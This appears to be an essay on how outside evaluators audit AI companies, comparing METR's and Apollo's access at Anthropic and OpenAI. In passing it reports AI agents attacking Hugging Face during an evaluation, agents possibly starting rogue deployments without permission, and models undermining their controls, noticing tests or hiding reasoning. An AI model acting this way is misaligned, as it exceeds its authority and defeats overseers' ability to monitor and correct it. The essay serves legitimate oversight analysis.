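A developer may prefer useless research, because useful research could reveal a danger that delays a profitable release. Auditors can check for this by choosing serious warnings from the company's records and finding out who received each one, whether anyone investigated it, and whether the company delayed the release until it had an answer. Such a delay is stronger evidence of real effort than a written procedure for handling warnings, because it is more expensive to fake.

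## What do evaluators inside AI companies get to see?

An auditor needs access inside a company to trace a warning through its records, and until recently few outsiders had it. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it arranged outside tests of GPT-5's ability to hack, deceive people and work unaided for long periods. But outside testers have often received only a nearly finished model, shortly before release.

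Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss a lot. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model and responds to bad behavior, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also notice that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hopes to do such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a test of the finished model would have come too late.

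### How much an auditor takes on trust

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, she relies heavily on what the company gives her, and her conclusions mainly cover one system. For example, she might run her own tests on a model but have to trust that it is the one the company actually uses. At level 2, she sees more non-public information and assesses the company as a whole. She might read the messages in which managers decided to release a model, instead of asking them why they did. At level 3 she takes still less on trust, and at level 4 she can rule out any significant deception by the company.

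Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, so they want companies and auditors to begin pilots while researchers develop better methods.

Ruling out deception is hard because even a large random sample of a company's records can't include a computing job that the company left out of them. An auditor would need an independent way to confirm that the records were complete.

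An audit's conclusions go out of date as systems change, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to periodically re-examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. Auditors would also investigate after a major release or accident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

Auditors would get access to the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, staff and information on how the developer allocates computing power. That information would help the public most in finding out how much the developer invests in safety, but it is also the easiest to leave out of an agreement to assess whether a particular model is dangerous.

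### One assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried assessing companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI was improving.

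METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

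The companies had less control over this report than over earlier ones. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. But none of the companies could veto the public report, and they saw a draft only a week before METR planned to publish it.

However, any company could leave the project without METR telling anyone. Suppose ten companies take part in such an assessment, three have serious problems, and all three leave. Readers would see seven reassuring results and never learn that the other three had taken part. The companies could also remove information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the removals highly relevant to its conclusions.

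METR has been unusually frank that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and the terms may have been necessary to get four rivals to participate. But without comparisons, customers and officials can't reward the company that took the most care.

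### METR inside Anthropic

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted, nonpublic version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But someone who reviews a document mostly sees what the company decided to write down.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (Reuters, via CNA). They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News).

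METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

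So far, only METR has an employee's level of access at Anthropic, which plans to offer other evaluators less. Those with the least access will investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio has this kind of arrangement, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Others will receive more information and be able to publish without permission.

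METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers of the assessment couldn't judge the evidence that Anthropic had redacted, but they could at least take its absence into account.

### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI first tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and had to use OpenAI devices that stayed in the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

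METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

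| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Much the same as internal risk teams, except customer data, legal advice and architecture | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, monitoring records | Approved models and safety documents | The inner workings of models |
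| Staff | Six | – | Six | – | – |
| Duration | – | One training run in the first phase | Four months | – | – |
| Choice of topic | Broad: models, safety practices and risk management | METR sets priorities within the chosen run | Four agreed claims | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging training |
| Interviews | Staff encouraged to share information | Unclear | Staff on OpenAI's approved list, others after telling OpenAI | Approved researchers | Unclear |
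| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavorable | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| Publication | Without permission | After redaction | Two reports, after redaction | After redaction | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's staff will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether tests can provoke this behavior. They will also look for it during internal use and check whether people could detect it from the models' reasoning.

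OpenAI can limit Apollo's access to particular models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information makes it look bad. If a redaction weakens the evidence for a finding, Apollo can explain how.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces posts in which Apollo says it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

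If OpenAI normally confirms what its staff say, a refusal will look suspicious. But if its lawyers routinely refuse, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company is hiding a problem. Apollo could help by publishing how many confirmations it asked for and how many it got.

Goodfire's agreement is the least useful to outsiders. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about them.

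### Does this meet Altman's promise?

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Several researchers say the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none has access to Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

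Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and has given each evaluator different terms. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

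OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Neither reply shows that OpenAI has kept the promise. An employee who could discuss work only with colleagues on a list, and had no access to Slack, would struggle to do her job. But evaluators with a narrow question can investigate it thoroughly. If Apollo's six researchers work full time, they will have about 500 working days in total, compared with about 32 for METR and Redwood in the summer pilot. Mowshowitz seems right to welcome the agreements as credible and voluntary while saying that they do not meet Altman's commitment.

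### Too much to read

An evaluator with an employee's access also has far more material than she can read. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first allowed them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours, enough to read 4,320 documents at two minutes each if they do nothing else. The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they warned that the agents had much worse judgment than people. Mother Jones reported that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' analyses often left out important details or were wrong or overconfident.

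AI can narrow the search, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 50 of 100,000 documents contain important evidence. An AI reader that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would pass on about 5,040 documents. At two minutes each, people would need 168 hours to read them, more time than the investigators had. The five important documents the AI missed would probably stay hidden. The evaluators' AI systems may also have the same weaknesses as the ones they are investigating.

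More time and people would help evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up. His company could benefit from demand for more outside checks, but he is surely right that the number of evaluators should grow as AI systems do more of a company's work.

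Reading a random sample would also help. If evaluators read only what an AI flags or what employees recommend, they can't tell how much they are missing. If they also read 500 unflagged documents chosen at random and find nothing important, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.6% of the unflagged documents matter. In the example, though, that could still be several hundred documents. Sampling can therefore miss a single serious incident, even when it shows that a problem is uncommon.

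### Secrets that are also evidence

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. An evaluator could take valuable ideas to a rival, and giving outsiders access to internal systems creates more accounts for hackers to attack. Developers also have a duty to protect their customers' data. Anthropic says model architectures have a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times. A researcher might be able to describe a new architecture in a few sentences, whereas nobody can memorize the billions of numbers that make up a model.

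Knowing a model's architecture can also help an evaluator spot danger. Today's leading models write out much of their reasoning, so people have a chance to notice a harmful plan. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned that new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may not find out whether a model's reasoning is still readable until the model is finished, when the developer may already have spent billions on it.

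Developers could give evaluators limited access to such secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. One of these members might read the design of a planned model and tell the others only whether the design would let the model do more of its reasoning out of sight. AI could also summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to hand over. The company's board and, in some cases, a regulator could receive the full report, while the public saw a redacted version.

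Evaluators also need to keep some information from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer who sees the test questions in advance can spoil the test. This is a particular problem for an evaluator who works on the developer's own computers. If the company can read her searches, it can find out what she suspects before she has finished looking. An agreement should therefore also limit what the company may record about its evaluators.

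### Lessons from bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks have teams of examiners. In 2012, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase.

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on risky trades that federal examiners had failed to stop. According to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank left data about this portfolio out of its routine reports to the regulator. The regulator failed to investigate when the bank repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits. Even a large team of examiners can fail if it relies on the company's summaries and doesn't follow up on warnings.

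Examiners may also become too sympathetic to the people they see every day. In David Beim's 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one employee said in an interview that she saw this happen within three weeks. Rotating evaluators would help prevent it, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how the company works.

Who sends the examiner also matters. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered the banks' ratings nearly twice as often as state supervisors did. The schedule largely rules out the possibility that federal supervisors got worse banks. If AI companies can choose between evaluators who differ this much, they can influence the result without pressuring anyone.

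Unlike METR and Apollo, bank examiners have a legal right to be inside the banks they examine, so a bank can't remove them for finding too much. But their findings are mostly confidential. If a government copied bank supervision exactly, it would learn more about AI companies, but the public might learn less than it now does from METR.

### Paying evaluators

METR accepts access and free use of models from AI companies, but no payment. Its *Featured Research* lists five partnerships between March and August 2026, three of them with Anthropic alone. An evaluator in this position can still lose much of its work if one company stops cooperating.

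The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, Mowshowitz notes. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value its independence. But an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates still has a reason to stay on friendly terms with it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

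An independent body could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to every developer, much as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise $40 million from a company with revenue of $40 billion, enough to pay 80 evaluators at $500,000 each. Donations could also pay for some of the work, but the donors may own shares in AI companies.

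Compulsory fees do not guarantee independence if companies can choose who receives them. The US Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees paid by the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of its revenue. Banks could switch regulators by changing their legal form. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency, which critics had long considered too lenient.

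A fee also wouldn't give evaluators access. Even with an unlimited budget, METR could still depend on Anthropic's goodwill for a laptop that connects to Anthropic's systems. To be independent, an evaluator needs both an income and a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

### What the law adds

The White House Accord gives evaluators no such right, because it is voluntary. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it says include independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's promise. A company can apparently satisfy the accord while giving evaluators much less access than an employee has.

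Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would solve the problem of silent exits, since a missing report would be obvious. But AI changes a lot in a year, and evaluators could easily end up assessing safeguards for models the company had already replaced. How much the audit reveals will also depend on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had some protection from lawsuits, which would give them a strong reason to seek certification. But if these organizations competed for developers' business, they might lower their standards, as the savings banks' regulator seems to have done. Another California bill, AB 1405, also in its 2025 form, would have made AI auditors register with the state and let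 people report their misconduct. This could discourage bad auditing, but it would not give good auditors access to developers.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it doesn't yet require any developer to admit an evaluator. Developers that follow the EU's voluntary code must usually have outsiders test their most capable models before release, but testing a model requires much less access than working inside the company.

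### Looking for effort instead of danger

Most of these arrangements are meant to find out whether a company's models are dangerous. An evaluator could answer that question correctly and still learn little about safety effort. If Apollo finds that a model has not tried to undermine its controls, the reason may be that OpenAI trained it carefully or that the model is not capable enough to try.

METR's work at OpenAI could reveal more about the quality of the company's effort. METR will look for misaligned behavior, including failures that the company's own tests missed, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. METR could estimate the number of failures in a similar way. Suppose OpenAI has found 30 kinds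 of failure and METR independently finds 20. If 15 of METR's were already on OpenAI's list, there are probably about 40 in all, including five that nobody has found. If only five were on the list, there are probably about 120, and OpenAI has missed most of them.

This method works only if METR searches in its own way. If METR and OpenAI use the same tests, they will find and miss the same failures, and OpenAI's work will look more thorough than it is. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests could help, because it is supposed to identify what those tests leave out.

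As OpenAI has described them, none of its four agreements covers how much it spends on safety. Someone who sees every record from one training run still can't tell how many chips the company gave to alignment research or how many requests it refused. METR has a better chance of learning this at Anthropic, which has said that embedded evaluators will monitor its figures on AI development, including the share of research computing power that goes to safety. But a company's risk assessment team doesn't necessarily see its budgets or a full list of its chips, and METR would need both to confirm Anthropic's figure of 6%.

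No outside evaluator has yet used inside access to check progress in automated alignment. The closest example is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. It also draws on non-public evidence from an earlier review, including five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. The problems included the sample and the wording of the questions, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at the kind of judgment staff were asked to make.

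METR's review showed that Anthropic's evidence was weak. But the review was about the risks of automating AI research in general, and METR could not have used it to find out whether alignment research was getting better. To find that out, evaluators would have to choose alignment projects at random from the company's records, including abandoned ones, and have independent experts repeat the experiments and judge the conclusions. METR's six staff may now have enough access to do this at Anthropic, but it would leave them less time to look for dangers in models the company is already using.
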